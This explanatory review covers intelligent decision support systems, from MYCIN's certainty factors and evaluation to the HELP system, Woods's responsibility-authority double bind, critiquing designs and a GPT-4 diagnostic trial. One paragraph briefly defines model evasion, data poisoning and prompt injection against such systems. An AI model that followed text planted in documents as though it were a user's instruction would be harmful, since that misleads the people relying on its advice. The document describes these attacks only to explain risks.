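# Known shortcomings of intelligent decision support systems and their proposed remedies

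## What is an intelligent decision support system, and what are its known shortcomings?

A decision support system is software that helps a person decide by organising information, predicting outcomes or proposing what to do. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces the use of these systems back to the 1970s, and people now consult them when choosing drugs, judging loan applications or planning military operations. A system counts as intelligent when it does part of this work with techniques from artificial intelligence (AI), either drawing conclusions from the recorded knowledge of experts or applying patterns that a computer has extracted from past data. Its users may be specialists or beginners. *Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems* (2022) mentions an app that guides dental students to a diagnosis through questions, and a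 program that writes reports to justify its advice in nuclear emergencies.

The user of an intelligent decision support system makes the final decision and is responsible for it, whereas an automated system decides by itself. For example, a bank's computer makes a decision when it blocks a card payment, but it only gives advice when it flags the payment and an employee chooses whether to block it. *Enhancing Academic Advisement with Case-Based Reasoning* (2026) makes the same distinction within case-based reasoning, a technique that solves a new problem by retrieving similar old ones. Some case-based systems produce the solution themselves, while an advisory system may only retrieve the old cases for a person to reason from.

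Most research on AI advice assumes the fixed sequence described in *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (2026): a model makes a prediction, the system turns it into a recommendation, and the user accepts or rejects it. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) traces this arrangement to automation. When a model was more accurate than people, the simplest way to involve them was to show them the model's answer. Other systems set out evidence for and against a hypothesis, or only ask the user probing questions.

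### How a case becomes advice

In the early 1970s, researchers at Stanford University began work on MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on antibiotics. It remains the standard example of a rule-based system, which reasons from if-then rules written by or with experts. Its designers had reason to think physicians needed help. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of the project's own history, cites a 1972 study of a 500-bed hospital in which a panel of physicians and pharmacists judged only 13% of antibiotic treatments rational and 66% clearly irrational. Choosing a treatment is difficult partly because a laboratory usually needs at least a day or two to identify an organism, and a very ill patient cannot wait that long. The physician has to work out from partial evidence whether the infection matters, which organism is probably causing it, which drugs might work,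 and which of those suits the patient.

MYCIN had two main parts, a knowledge base that held the rules and an inference engine that applied them. Shortliffe, in *Details of the Consultation System*, describes a version with 200 rules, a number that grew to almost 500 by 1978. One of them, in plain words, runs as follows:

> If the organism stains gram-negative, and it is rod-shaped, and it grows in the presence of oxygen, then conclude with certainty 0.8 that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae (a large family of gut bacteria).

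MYCIN's inference engine worked backwards from a goal rather than running through its rules in order, a method called backward chaining. The goal was to recommend treatment if some organism required it, so the engine searched for rules that could settle whether one did. One rule stated that organisms associated with significant disease require therapy. To determine significance, the engine used another rule, which treated an organism from a normally sterile site, such as the blood, as probably significant. No rule could infer where a culture had come from, so the program prompted the physician for the site. A forward-chaining system starts from the data and applies whatever rules fit. Because MYCIN started from the goal, most of its questions were relevant to the advice.

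The 0.8 in the rule is a certainty factor, a number between −1 (the hypothesis is certainly false) and +1 (certainly true) that the experts attached to the conclusion. When the evidence itself was doubtful, the program took the weakest condition and multiplied. Suppose that the gram stain is certain (1.0), the rod shape fairly sure (0.8) and the growth in oxygen less so (0.6). The premise then has a certainty of 0.6, and the conclusion gets 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. If two rules support the same hypothesis with certainties X and Y, the combined certainty is

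Z = X + Y(1 − X).

If one rule gives 0.6 and another gives 0.5, the combined certainty is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The second rule closes half the gap between 0.6 and full certainty, and the order of the rules does not affect the result.

The formula is convenient, but *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, written by members of the project, describes several odd consequences. Certainty rises quickly towards 1 even when every rule is weak. Ten rules of 0.3 each, for example, yield 0.97. Contrary evidence caused a worse problem, because the early program combined the evidence for and against a hypothesis separately and then subtracted one total from the other. A single opposing rule of 0.8 could therefore reduce a hypothesis with support of 0.999 to 0.199. MYCIN disregarded anything at or below 0.2, so one opposing rule could cancel eight or nine supporting ones. In about 1977 the team changed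 the calculation for conflicting evidence, dividing the sum of the two factors by 1 minus the smaller of their magnitudes, which raised the result in the same case to 0.99.

A certainty factor is also not a probability, because experts raised the numbers for dangerous organisms. For instance, they gave *Pseudomonas* extra weight in burned patients partly because it is common in these patients, but also because it often kills and resists common antibiotics. A conclusion with certainty 0.8 therefore does not mean that eight in ten such patients have the organism. Shortliffe himself came to prefer belief networks, which represent how facts depend on one another and follow the rules of probability. *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, which he wrote with Heckerman, recommends them.

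After MYCIN listed the likely organisms, it looked up how often each drug worked against them in Stanford's laboratory (0.96 for gentamicin against *Pseudomonas*, 0.65 for carbenicillin). It then checked the best candidate for reasons not to give it to the patient. If the physician had already started a drug that might work, MYCIN did not necessarily recommend changing it.

Developers build a learned model from past cases with known outcomes instead of writing its rules by hand. An algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, until the model's outputs fit those outcomes well. A simple model multiplies each finding about a new patient, such as age or a blood value, by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. A deep neural network passes the findings through many layers of similar arithmetic and can have millions of weights or more.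 Someone then picks a threshold, and a score above it triggers an alert or a recommendation.

In its observations preceding *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report it commissioned from Arthur Holland Michel, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives the military example of a learned system that might identify an object as a missile by how closely it matches the objects labelled "missiles" in its training data. A user cannot predict such a system's output by reading rules, as they could with rule-based software. The ICRC's own contrast, that rule-based software always returns the same output for the same input, is slightly inaccurate because a trained model whose weights no longer change normally does so too.

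Some intelligent decision support systems are built on a large language model, which is a learned model trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next. The system gives the model a description of the case, often with guidelines or records retrieved by a search, and the model generates advice as prose. Wood and colleagues list briefings, draft reports and narrative explanations among the uses that vendors advertise to armed forces. The user can ask follow-up questions, which a bare score does not allow. But a fluent paragraph may not contain a probability, which makes it harder to check against outcomes.

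### How to tell whether the advice is accurate

Evaluations often report sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a system flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true ones, and it depends heavily on how common the condition is. If 20 of 1,000 patients have a disease, a system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 18 of the 20 sick patients, but also 98 of the 980 healthy ones. Only 18 of its 116 alarms, about 16%, are correct.

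Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the patients to whom a well-calibrated model assigns a 30% risk, about 30 in 100 have the condition. A model can rank patients correctly and still be badly calibrated, for example if it doubles every risk.

These measures describe only the model. They do not measure joint performance, which is how well the user and the system decide together compared with either alone. A sensitive system adds nothing if its users ignore it, and can do harm if they follow its mistakes.

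### Five recurring complaints

One complaint is that developers build these systems around the technology and neglect the user. MYCIN's designers first envisioned a program that would monitor prescriptions and warn of bad ones. It would have needed data from the pharmacy, the clinical laboratory and the bacteriology service, which were on three separate computers. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* recounts that a consultation by dialogue appealed to the team partly because it avoided the work of linking these computers. Physicians had to type in the data instead. The program asked its questions in an order that depended on the arbitrary order of its rules. Shortliffe reports that physicians were annoyed when the basic questions did not come first, so the team forced the program to begin with them. MYCIN's advice did well in evaluations, but physicians never used the system in routine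 care.

Another shortcoming is that people do not trust the advice. Trust here means a user's belief that the system will help in an uncertain situation, while reliance is what the user does with the advice, regardless of that belief. In *Security Barriers to Trustworthy AI-Driven Cyber Threat Intelligence in Finance* (2026), several practitioners who defend financial firms against cyberattacks described models that raised alerts their analysts did not understand. The analysts could lose confidence as a result. These are self-reports, not measurements of behaviour. There is also evidence that some users rely on the advice too much. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* cites work in which novices did this, while experts fell back on their own judgement.

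Critics also object that nobody can understand the models, a problem known as opacity. MYCIN largely avoided this problem. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, shows that a physician who typed WHY got the relevant rule in English. By contrast, the ICRC imagines a system that reports with 85% confidence that a vehicle is an enemy tank and recommends a strike with long-range artillery. An officer cannot tell from this output which features of the image produced the 85% or what assumptions the system used about civilians nearby, so even an officer willing to check the output may have no way to do so.

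Critics also fault these systems for what engineers call brittleness, a sharp fall in performance on cases a system wasn't built for. MYCIN's rules at first covered only bacteria, so it couldn't handle viral or fungal infections until the team added such organisms for its work on meningitis. Its drug statistics came from a single hospital, and another hospital with different resistance patterns would have had to replace them. Brittleness is harder to spot in learned models because no list of rules shows where their competence ends. The ICRC points out that in war, an enemy who changes tactics can quickly make the training data obsolete.

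Finally, attackers can deliberately mislead these systems. Several participants in *Security Barriers to Trustworthy AI-Driven Cyber Threat Intelligence in Finance* had already encountered model evasion, in which an attacker crafts an input so that the model produces a wrong output, or data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the model's training data. Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a document and the model follows it as if it were an instruction from the user.

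### Faults of the model, the user and the fit between them

Opacity, brittleness and vulnerability to attack are mainly problems with the model, while misplaced trust is mainly a problem with the user. A dialogue that takes too long for a busy ward reflects a poor fit between the two, even if the model and the physician are both excellent. This division is rough because a problem in one place tends to cause problems in another. *Position* (2025), a paper on how human factors change the effect of attacks, argues that when a person makes the final decision, the damage depends on that person's response as well as the model's error. A few conspicuous mistakes can quickly erode trust, so an attacker might benefit just by making a good system look unreliable.

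Wood and colleagues mainly argue that a complaint about one kind of system does not automatically apply to another. One of their examples from military planning is MetaConstellation, a platform from the software company Palantir that combines data from satellites, radar, other sensors and social media posts. According to the company, learned models detect vehicles and extract information from text, rules set by the user trigger notifications, and staff can query the platform in plain English. An analyst can read and correct the notification rules but has no comparable way to inspect the vision model. The vision model may also do badly on terrain missing from its training images, and a false social media post could cause the text model to extract false information.

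A commander using such a system may have very little time. Holland Michel reports estimates that these tools could cut some steps in finding and analysing targets from hours to minutes, and others from minutes to seconds. The ICRC worries that people with so little time will become a "rubber stamp" for the machine's output. They would still formally have the final decision, but a more accurate or transparent model would not by itself give them the time to make it.

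## Why did accurate systems go unused?

MYCIN never entered routine care, but not because its advice was poor. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) asked outside specialists to compare its prescriptions for meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord, with those of Stanford physicians. MYCIN received the highest rating.

A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked picked ten difficult cases from the records of a county hospital. The cases had to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis. The team wrote a summary of each case up to the start of treatment and ran MYCIN on it. Five infectious disease specialists from the Stanford faculty, a postdoctoral fellow, a resident and a medical student prescribed from the same summaries, with access to textbooks and no time limit. The treatment the patient had actually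 received was the tenth prescription. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all ten in random order and in a uniform format, without knowing that one prescriber was a computer program. A prescription counted as acceptable if it matched the evaluator's own choice or seemed a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most evaluators (of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
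|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 34 to 50 (42.5–62.5%) | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 |
| Postdoctoral fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN beat the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80, so it is safer to say it prescribed about as well as the specialists. The differences among prescribers were statistically significant, but that test covered all ten at once, including the student. The evaluators also disagreed with one another. In one case, four prescribed penicillin, as MYCIN did, while the other four wanted to add a second drug and marked MYCIN's choice unacceptable. The physicians who had treated the patients never missed a treatable organism either, but this was partly because they prescribed broadly. In six of the ten cases, they gave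 two or three drugs where one or none would have been enough.

The study by Yu and colleagues evaluated MYCIN's advice, but not its use in practice. Nobody in the study had to decide whether the program was worth consulting, or find time on a ward to answer its questions. Yu and colleagues acknowledged that they had not yet examined whether practising physicians would accept MYCIN or whether it would help their patients.

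### Why MYCIN's builders never put it on the wards

*Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, a retrospective chapter by MYCIN's builders, gives several reasons why the project ended. The program still needed knowledge about other infections, two of the physicians who could have supplied it were leaving Stanford, and funding was hard to find. The researchers had also become more interested in building a new system that corrected the weaknesses in MYCIN's design. MYCIN worked, and a clinical trial would have taken relatively little extra effort, but the researchers decided against one because they expected physicians to reject the program.

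MYCIN's developers had mundane reasons for expecting physicians not to use it. Most physicians seemed satisfied with the way they chose antibiotics, despite what studies of prescribing showed. A physician who did want advice would have had to find a free terminal, log on and answer a series of questions, often by retyping laboratory results. MYCIN ran on a shared research computer and paused between questions when the computer was busy. A consultation could take 30 minutes or even an hour. The team didn't have the resources to link MYCIN to the laboratory computers, and even that link would not have made the research computer reliable enough for physicians.

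One annoyance was that a physician who knew the crucial fact could not volunteer it to MYCIN and had to wait for the right question. The builders did not want to have to make the program understand free English text, so they had it ask questions that a physician could answer in a word or two. They chose backward chaining in large part for this reason. Alain Bonnet, a visiting researcher, wrote an addition called BAOBAB that accepted a description of the patient at the start, but it never worked well enough for the team to include it.

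Strictly speaking, physicians never rejected MYCIN. Its builders predicted that they would, and stopped active work on the program in late 1978. Over the next five years, new antibiotics made its knowledge badly out of date. The prediction was plausible, but it is weaker evidence about users than a failed trial would have been.

### Woods's analysis

In 1985, David Woods argued in *Cognitive Technologies* that problems like these came from how developers defined their task. They set out to build a machine that usually gave the right answer, and they judged it by whether it did. He cited the meningitis evaluation as an example. They left the user to do anything the machine could not.

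Woods imagined a typical session with a computer consultant. The user starts the session, supplies the data the machine asks for, and accepts or overrides its solution. The user only gathers data for the machine and filters out its bad answers, in effect serving as an interface between the machine and the world. The machine controls the conversation because it determines which questions come up and when. Woods cited earlier research on people working with machines, including a study of a steel mill, as evidence that such control can harm the performance of the user and of the whole system.

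Developers who treat accuracy and acceptance as separate matters tend to blame physicians for ignoring good advice, and see their own job as winning them over. Some designers proposed adding useful features to the same computer, such as data entry forms and standard reports. Others suggested letting physicians enter facts they considered important, even if the program didn't use those facts. Woods thought that when users rejected a system, the cause was very often a flaw in how the system and the user worked together.

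The user of such a system is still responsible for the outcome. In principle the user can also overrule the machine, but Woods doubted that this authority was real in practice. Suppose a physician disagrees with a program that is usually right. If the patient dies, she is responsible even if she followed the program, and if she overruled it, she will have to explain why. Woods called this the responsibility-authority double bind. He expected people in this position either to reject all of the machine's advice, finding some reason to call the machine unreliable, or to accept all of it and effectively give up the decision. The latter is close to what researchers now call automation bias. A physician who refers a patient to a human specialist usually avoids the double bind, because the specialist takes over the responsibility along with the decision. Other researchers had already observed the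 double bind with decision aids that did not use AI.

To avoid both habits, a user has to tell good advice from bad. Very little was known in 1985 about how well people do this. An experienced user might notice that an answer looks odd for the type of problem, or remember that the machine tends to fail in similar situations. The machine's confidence scores may not help much. Woods pointed out that these scores often only rank the possibilities, although they are displayed as if the differences between scores were meaningful.

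The user could also solve the whole problem independently and compare answers, but then the machine saves no work. Woods quoted a description of circuit designers with this problem. Their program would lay out a circuit but leave five wires for the engineer to connect. The engineer did not know why the program had placed anything where it did, so he had to rethink the design from the beginning.

Filtering a machine's answers takes expertise, which people keep by using it. Someone who only checks answers gets less practice at producing them, and may gradually lose the ability to spot errors. Woods raised this as an open question and had no measurements from expert systems. He also reported a commercial pressure that could make this loss worse. Some developers were reluctant to explain their system's advice because a competitor could learn from a collection of explanations how to build a similar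 product. Others feared that an employee who became skilled by reading good explanations would leave and compete with the company.

Developers can also work on the wrong problem. Experts who often misdiagnose do not necessarily need a machine that diagnoses. They may be fixating, which means settling on one explanation early and no longer considering others, and a machine that announces its own diagnosis might make that worse. If they are overlooking important data, a display that draws attention to it could help more than a second opinion. Woods therefore wanted designers to find out first where the existing work goes wrong.

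Some of the evidence comes from advice between people. Alty and Coombs studied university computer users who went to an adviser for help. In the unsatisfactory meetings, the adviser asked for specific information, thought about it and announced a solution with little explanation. The solution usually solved a problem, but often not the one the user had. In the more successful meetings, the two shared control of the conversation and worked out together what the problem was. The unsatisfactory meetings closely resemble a consultation with a computer system, but this is only an analogy because the study did not test such a system.

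Woods's consultant was hypothetical, and he left readers to judge how closely real systems resembled it. MYCIN's dialogue fits his description well. But no physician used MYCIN in regular practice, where the double bind or the loss of skill could have developed, so it provides no evidence of either.

### The "Greek Oracle"

The developers of INTERNIST-1, another medical program, came to a similar view of their own work. The project began at the University of Pittsburgh in the early 1970s and tried to diagnose diseases across all of general internal medicine. In *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, Miller (2010) recalls that he and his colleagues tested it on difficult published cases in 1982. It performed impressively, although it could not properly represent how severe a disease was or how symptoms developed over time.

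A clinician typically took 60 to 90 minutes to translate a single patient's findings into the program's vocabulary of 5,000 terms, type them in and watch the program work through them. Only people with access to a research computer at Stanford could run the program directly.

*The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* (Miller and Masarie, 1990) argued that early developers had been too ambitious about what a diagnostic program should do, and that this had contributed to the programs' poor acceptance. An "oracle" program takes in a complete case and delivers the diagnosis. Miller objected that few clinicians lose all their diagnostic ability when they meet a difficult case, and that most need help with only part of it. Quick Medical Reference (QMR), the successor to INTERNIST-1, kept the same medical knowledge but let clinicians ask smaller questions, such as which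 diseases resemble acute gout, and get answers in seconds or a few minutes.

Miller (1994), in *Medical Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, reported that many kinds of diagnostic system, most of them simple, had become common. He accepted the familiar complaint that no single diagnostic system was in widespread use, but called it misleading for this reason.

### From long dialogues to constant alerts

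Once a hospital keeps its records on a computer, a program can read the data directly and interrupt the physician only when something looks wrong. The physician no longer has to gather the data but still has to filter the alerts, and may now have to do so many times a day. People who see too many unhelpful alerts tend to stop paying attention to them, a problem known as alert fatigue.

Woods described models that help explain why accurate systems went unused. In these models, an automatic monitor raises an alarm, and a busy person then checks the evidence and decides whether to act. The pair can do better or worse than the monitor alone, depending on how they interact. The value of an alarm falls quickly if the monitor is biased towards raising one, even if it is good at distinguishing real problems from normal conditions.

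The model in the earlier example flagged 18 of 20 sick patients but also 98 of 980 healthy ones. If the scores of sick and healthy patients follow bell curves of equal width, lowering the threshold to catch 98% of the sick would also flag about 30% of the healthy, or roughly 300 people, and only one alarm in 16 would be correct. A threshold strict enough to flag just 1% of the healthy would make more than half of the alarms correct, but the system would miss about 8 of the 20 sick patients. A developer who mainly fears missing a case has good reason to choose the low threshold, but users then waste attention on false alarms.

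Fujimori, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Acceptance, Barriers, and Facilitators to Implementing Artificial Intelligence–Based Decision Support Systems*, list the reasons that earlier studies gave for the low use of clinical decision support: alert fatigue, poor usability, poor integration with a hospital's other software, and too little time to act on the advice. The researchers tried to avoid these problems in a system for emergency departments that warns of aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. A dissection can be fatal, and its symptoms often resemble those of harmless conditions. The machine-learning model reads the patient's chart as the physician fills it in. It was fairly accurate, ranking a patient who had a dissection above one who didn't about 90% of the time. To limit interruptions, the system shows an alert only when the estimated risk exceeds 9% or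 rises to more than four times the baseline.

Fourteen physicians at two Japanese hospitals tried the system on invented cases. All thought it would fit easily into their existing work, and ten said it was easy to use and did not interrupt them. On a five-point scale, they gave an average of 4.07 to the statement that it would be useful in their job. They were less sure that they intended to use it in the next three months (3.43) or that it would let them work faster (3.14). Six thought it unnecessary for typical cases, although six thought it could help with difficult ones. Two worried that it might bias their decisions.

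These answers suggest that a system can fit a physician's work well and still leave some physicians unconvinced that they need it, which also worried the MYCIN team. But the answers are first impressions from a 90-minute session, collected by the system's developers. None of the 14 had worked a shift with the system, so we can't tell from this study whether they would have tired of its alerts.

### HELP, a system that people used

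Clinicians at LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City did accept a computer's advice. The hospital developed its HELP system (Health Evaluation through Logical Processing) over about 20 years. According to Gardner (1999), one of its developers, HELP was the first hospital information system that both collected the patient data needed for clinical decisions and used a medical knowledge base to help make them. It stored laboratory results, nursing notes, orders and other data in one database, checked them continuously, and warned, for example, if a new drug conflicted with a patient's allergies or other medicines.

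*Evaluation of User Acceptance of a Clinical Expert System* (Gardner and Lundsgaarde, 1994) reports surveys of a hospital's 360 attending physicians in 1989 and its 960 nurses in 1990. Of these, 246 physicians (68%) and 374 nurses (39%) replied. Both groups thought computerised decision support was useful. The physicians did not think it increased their liability or reduced their power to decide. Their age, specialty and general experience with computers did not predict how satisfied they were.

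People who used HELP routinely, such as intensive care staff, liked it better than occasional users did. Gardner and Lundsgaarde took this as a sign that experience reduces resistance. Another explanation is that HELP did more for the staff who used it most. In intensive care it collected readings automatically from bedside monitors and drug pumps, and many nurses there said they appreciated this.

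Physicians had a reason to use HELP even when they didn't want advice, because they could look up laboratory results on it. MYCIN offered nothing comparable. When the survey asked physicians to rank HELP's features, 132 put laboratory results first and 20 put pharmacy alerts first. Among nurses, the numbers were 177 and 24. Physicians did value the advice, since alerts came second in their overall ranking. Staff were also impatient, and complained about slow responses even though HELP retrieved a laboratory result in under four seconds on average.

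The survey has weaknesses: Gardner was judging a system he had helped to build, the physicians' answers were not anonymous, and most of the nurses did not reply. Use was also partly compulsory. *Making clinical decisions on facts not feelings* reports that physicians and nurses at LDS Hospital had to order blood through the system and give a reason, which HELP then compared with the patient's data. They could override the system, but the quality assurance department reviewed every override. Patients receiving transfusions had an average hematocrit (the percentage of blood made up of red cells) of 25.5, down from 28.6, so the hospital was transfusing patients at lower levels than before. Nurses reported in the survey that some physicians would not enter their own blood orders.

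This arrangement partly resembles the double bind, because overriding the computer had a downside. But it also let physicians explain their reasons to colleagues who could look at the same data, which Woods's hypothetical user could not do.

Relias Media's *Computer Decision Support for Antibiotic Prescribing* describes a program at LDS Hospital for choosing antibiotics, which was also MYCIN's subject. The program was still in use at the time of writing, so physicians' attachment to their own judgement about antibiotics cannot be the whole reason that MYCIN went unused. The same source mentions an apparent consensus that a system must respond within 20 seconds to be helpful.

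### Could cost, liability or integration explain it?

Accurate systems went unused partly because of their cost. MYCIN's builders could not afford to connect it to the laboratories or adapt it to run on its own machine, and someone would also have had to keep its knowledge current. Miller estimates that the knowledge base behind INTERNIST-1 and QMR took about 50 person-years to build and maintain, even though the known findings of a typical disease change by only 1 to 3% a year. Knowledge about the best treatments goes out of date much faster, with a half-life of a few years. A hospital could therefore reasonably refuse to pay for the constant upkeep of a program that recommends drugs, even if the program was pleasant to use.

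There is less evidence on liability. Yu and colleagues left the legal questions open, and the double bind depends partly on the fear of blame. The physicians in Salt Lake City were not very worried about liability, but they were judging a system that their own hospital had developed and used for years. Regulation can also delay a system's first use. Fujimori and colleagues note that most clinical decision support systems in Japan need approval as medical devices, which takes time and effort.

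Integration probably explains more than either. MYCIN and INTERNIST-1 could take half an hour or more of a physician's time, largely because someone had to type in the data, whereas HELP used data the hospital was already collecting. In Woods's view, designers left data entry to the user because they had concentrated on building an expert machine, so he would not have regarded integration as a rival to his own explanation.

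The two explanations make different predictions about a system that reads the patient's record itself but still gives the user only an answer to accept or reject. If poor integration was the whole problem, users should be content with such a system, but if Woods was right, they would still face the double bind and struggle to spot wrong answers. HELP cannot show which explanation is right, because its users valued it mainly for the data. QMR seems a better test, because its developers kept the knowledge base and changed how clinicians used it. However, they also moved it from a distant research computer to a personal computer, so easier access alone could explain any increase in use.

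## What changes when the system is designed around its user?

Designers who start from the user first look for where decisions go wrong, as Woods recommended. In his view, the right kind of help depends on what they find. If people forget things or judge inconsistently, a machine that solves the same problem independently may be a useful check. If the work is dangerous, automating the decision may be best. People who fixate on one explanation need help exploring others.

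Woods also rejected the assumption that the user is incompetent. The user and the machine usually each know part of what matters. He therefore wanted an adviser that could answer questions about the user's own plan, such as what side effects a step would have or what must be true before it can work.

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, the computer scientist Tim Miller uses a lesion on a patient's back to show how such designs differ. Its colour, some scarring and occasional bleeding suggest basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer that rarely spreads, but its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against that diagnosis. If a physician has examined the lesion and thinks it is basal cell carcinoma, a conventional system might display "melanoma", a more dangerous cancer, and leave her to accept or reject the answer.

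### Comments on the user's own plan

A critiquing system waits for the user's plan and then comments on it. The physician would enter her diagnosis and intended treatment. The system might point out that the asymmetry and change of colour don't fit the diagnosis, and that she has not ordered a test to rule out melanoma. If it found no problem, it would not interrupt her.

Woods's early example was ATTENDING, a 1983 program that critiqued a physician's management plan. Langlotz and Shortliffe published work the same year on adapting a consultation program to critique its users' plans.

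A critiquing system can be useful even if it can't solve the whole case. For example, it can flag that nobody has measured a patient's blood pressure without being able to diagnose her. But it can only critique what the user has entered, and it is less useful to a beginner who has no plan yet.

### Reasons without a recommendation

The system can also work out an answer but withhold it from the user. *Intelligent Decision Assistance Versus Automated Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Kühl and Satzger, 2021) defines Intelligent Decision Assistance as AI that supports people and explains its reasoning without recommending explicit decisions or actions.

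Schemmer and colleagues want to prevent automation bias and the gradual loss of skill. Professionals who lose their skill can no longer challenge the model, and they become worse at labelling the examples developers use to train the next one. The researchers imagine an investment firm whose brokers have come to depend on AI. If new regulations make the model obsolete, a competitor whose brokers stayed in practice can build a replacement faster.

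In the lesion case, the physician might see which features counted most in the model's calculation, but she would not see the model's answer. She might also see similar lesions from past patients with their diagnoses, or the smallest change to this lesion that would have altered the answer.

Such information is difficult to give without revealing the model's answer. If eight of the ten most similar lesions were melanomas, the physician can guess what the model concluded. Schemmer and colleagues borrow a distinction between informative guidance, which doesn't imply what to do, and quasi-suggestive guidance, which makes no recommendation but lets the user infer one. Many explanations of a model's output are probably quasi-suggestive.

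Some earlier research supports withholding the answer. Schemmer and colleagues cite a study by Parkes in which explicit recommendations could lead to automation bias, while informative guidance did not. They also cite Montazemi and colleagues, who found that recommendations worked better for simpler tasks and informative guidance for more complex ones. Schemmer and colleagues expect their design to make people more engaged and more accurate than they would be alone, but they concede that it will most likely not outperform automation that is far better than the human.

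### Evidence for and against each option

Tim Miller compares decision support to two imaginary friends with good judgement. He thinks most systems resemble Bluster, who always tells you the right decision, even when unsure, and then justifies it. His alternative, which he calls evaluative AI, is closer to Prudence, who asks what you propose and gives you evidence for and against it.

His prototype for skin lesions starts with seven possible diagnoses and highlights the three it rates as likely: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis (a rough patch caused by sun damage). The physician selects basal cell carcinoma and sees the evidence for it (colour, scarring and bleeding) and against it (asymmetry, itchiness and colour change). She can then do the same for melanoma and compare the two. Intelligent Decision Assistance would explain the model's answer, whereas evaluative AI gives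 her the evidence for and against any diagnosis she selects, whether or not the model rates it as likely.

Miller based this design on research showing that experts often begin with an intuition and then look for evidence for or against it. He cites Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists, in which those who fixated on their initial idea did poorly and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The best decisions came from trainees who quickly reached a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. If that result holds generally, a system should help a physician test her first impression rather than try to suppress it.

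The model still has some influence in this design. A physician may never consider a diagnosis that the model has filtered out, so a mistake at that stage could be as harmful as a wrong recommendation. Miller also raises the more basic objection that people who ignore recommendations and explanations may ignore evidence too. He hopes that they will pay more attention because they control which options they examine, but he offers only a concept and a prototype and does not test this in an experiment.

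The closest evidence he cites is a study by Pfaff and colleagues, in which people made faster and more accurate decisions when given visual tools for exploring their options.

### Comparing the user's reasoning with a model's

Large language models make it possible to combine these ideas, because they can read a physician's reasoning in ordinary prose and respond to it. In an earlier study by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, access to an unmodified GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 alone scored much higher than the physicians did. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried to close this gap by changing how physicians and the model worked together. They wrote detailed instructions for GPT-4 rather than retraining it.

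In their design, the physician and the model each analyse the case. The system then produces a table of the candidate diagnoses, who proposed each one, and the arguments for and against it. For the lesion, the physician might list basal cell carcinoma first and the model melanoma. The table would show the disagreement and criticisms of both suggestions, and she could question the model before giving her final answer.

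Everett and colleagues randomly assigned 70 American physicians to one of two versions of the system. In one, 27 physicians saw the model's analysis before giving their own. In the other, 43 answered first, using ordinary reference sources, and then consulted the model. Each physician had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients. Graders who did not know where an answer came from scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

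| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary reference sources | 75% |
| Physicians who answered before consulting the model | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the model's analysis first | 85% |
| The model alone | 87% |

Both groups did significantly better with the model than physicians did without it. The differences between the two versions and between the physicians and the model alone were not statistically significant. Physicians who answered first improved their final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases after consulting the model, but did worse in 12.

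It is less clear that the comparison of reasoning caused the improvement. The physicians in the answer-first group scored 75% before they consulted the model, so part of their later gain could have come from looking at the case again. The physicians who saw the model's analysis first did at least as well, although their version was closer to an ordinary recommendation and the table was optional. No group received the model's answer without the rest of the design. Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over the earlier study to the new design, but their participants also had more experience with generative AI. Only 8% had never used it, compared with 32% in the earlier study.

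Asking the physician to answer first also had an unexpected drawback. The model was instructed to disregard her answers in its own analysis, but it did not always do so, which made it less useful as a second opinion. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had been given them, and only 3% of the time when it had not. In 10% of the cases in which physicians answered first, the model also failed to display the joint analysis.

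At least 95% of the physicians in each group said they would use the system in their daily work. But they had volunteered for a study about AI. The written cases also supplied the relevant findings, which a physician in a clinic has to collect by asking questions, examining the patient and ordering tests.

### A critiquing system in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a company that runs clinics in and around Nairobi, tested a critiquing system with real patients. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a supervised internship, provide most of the care. In 2019 and 2020, Penda introduced rule-based reminders for some common conditions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that these reminders and other improvements raised adherence to guidelines from a national baseline of 40% to over 90% within a year. But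 the rules covered only a small part of what clinicians handled.

In 2024 Penda added AI Consult, a tool that used a language model. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* describes how clinicians pressed a button and chose one of several prompts. The most thorough prompt returned several paragraphs of feedback. Clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits, and often did not act on correct feedback.

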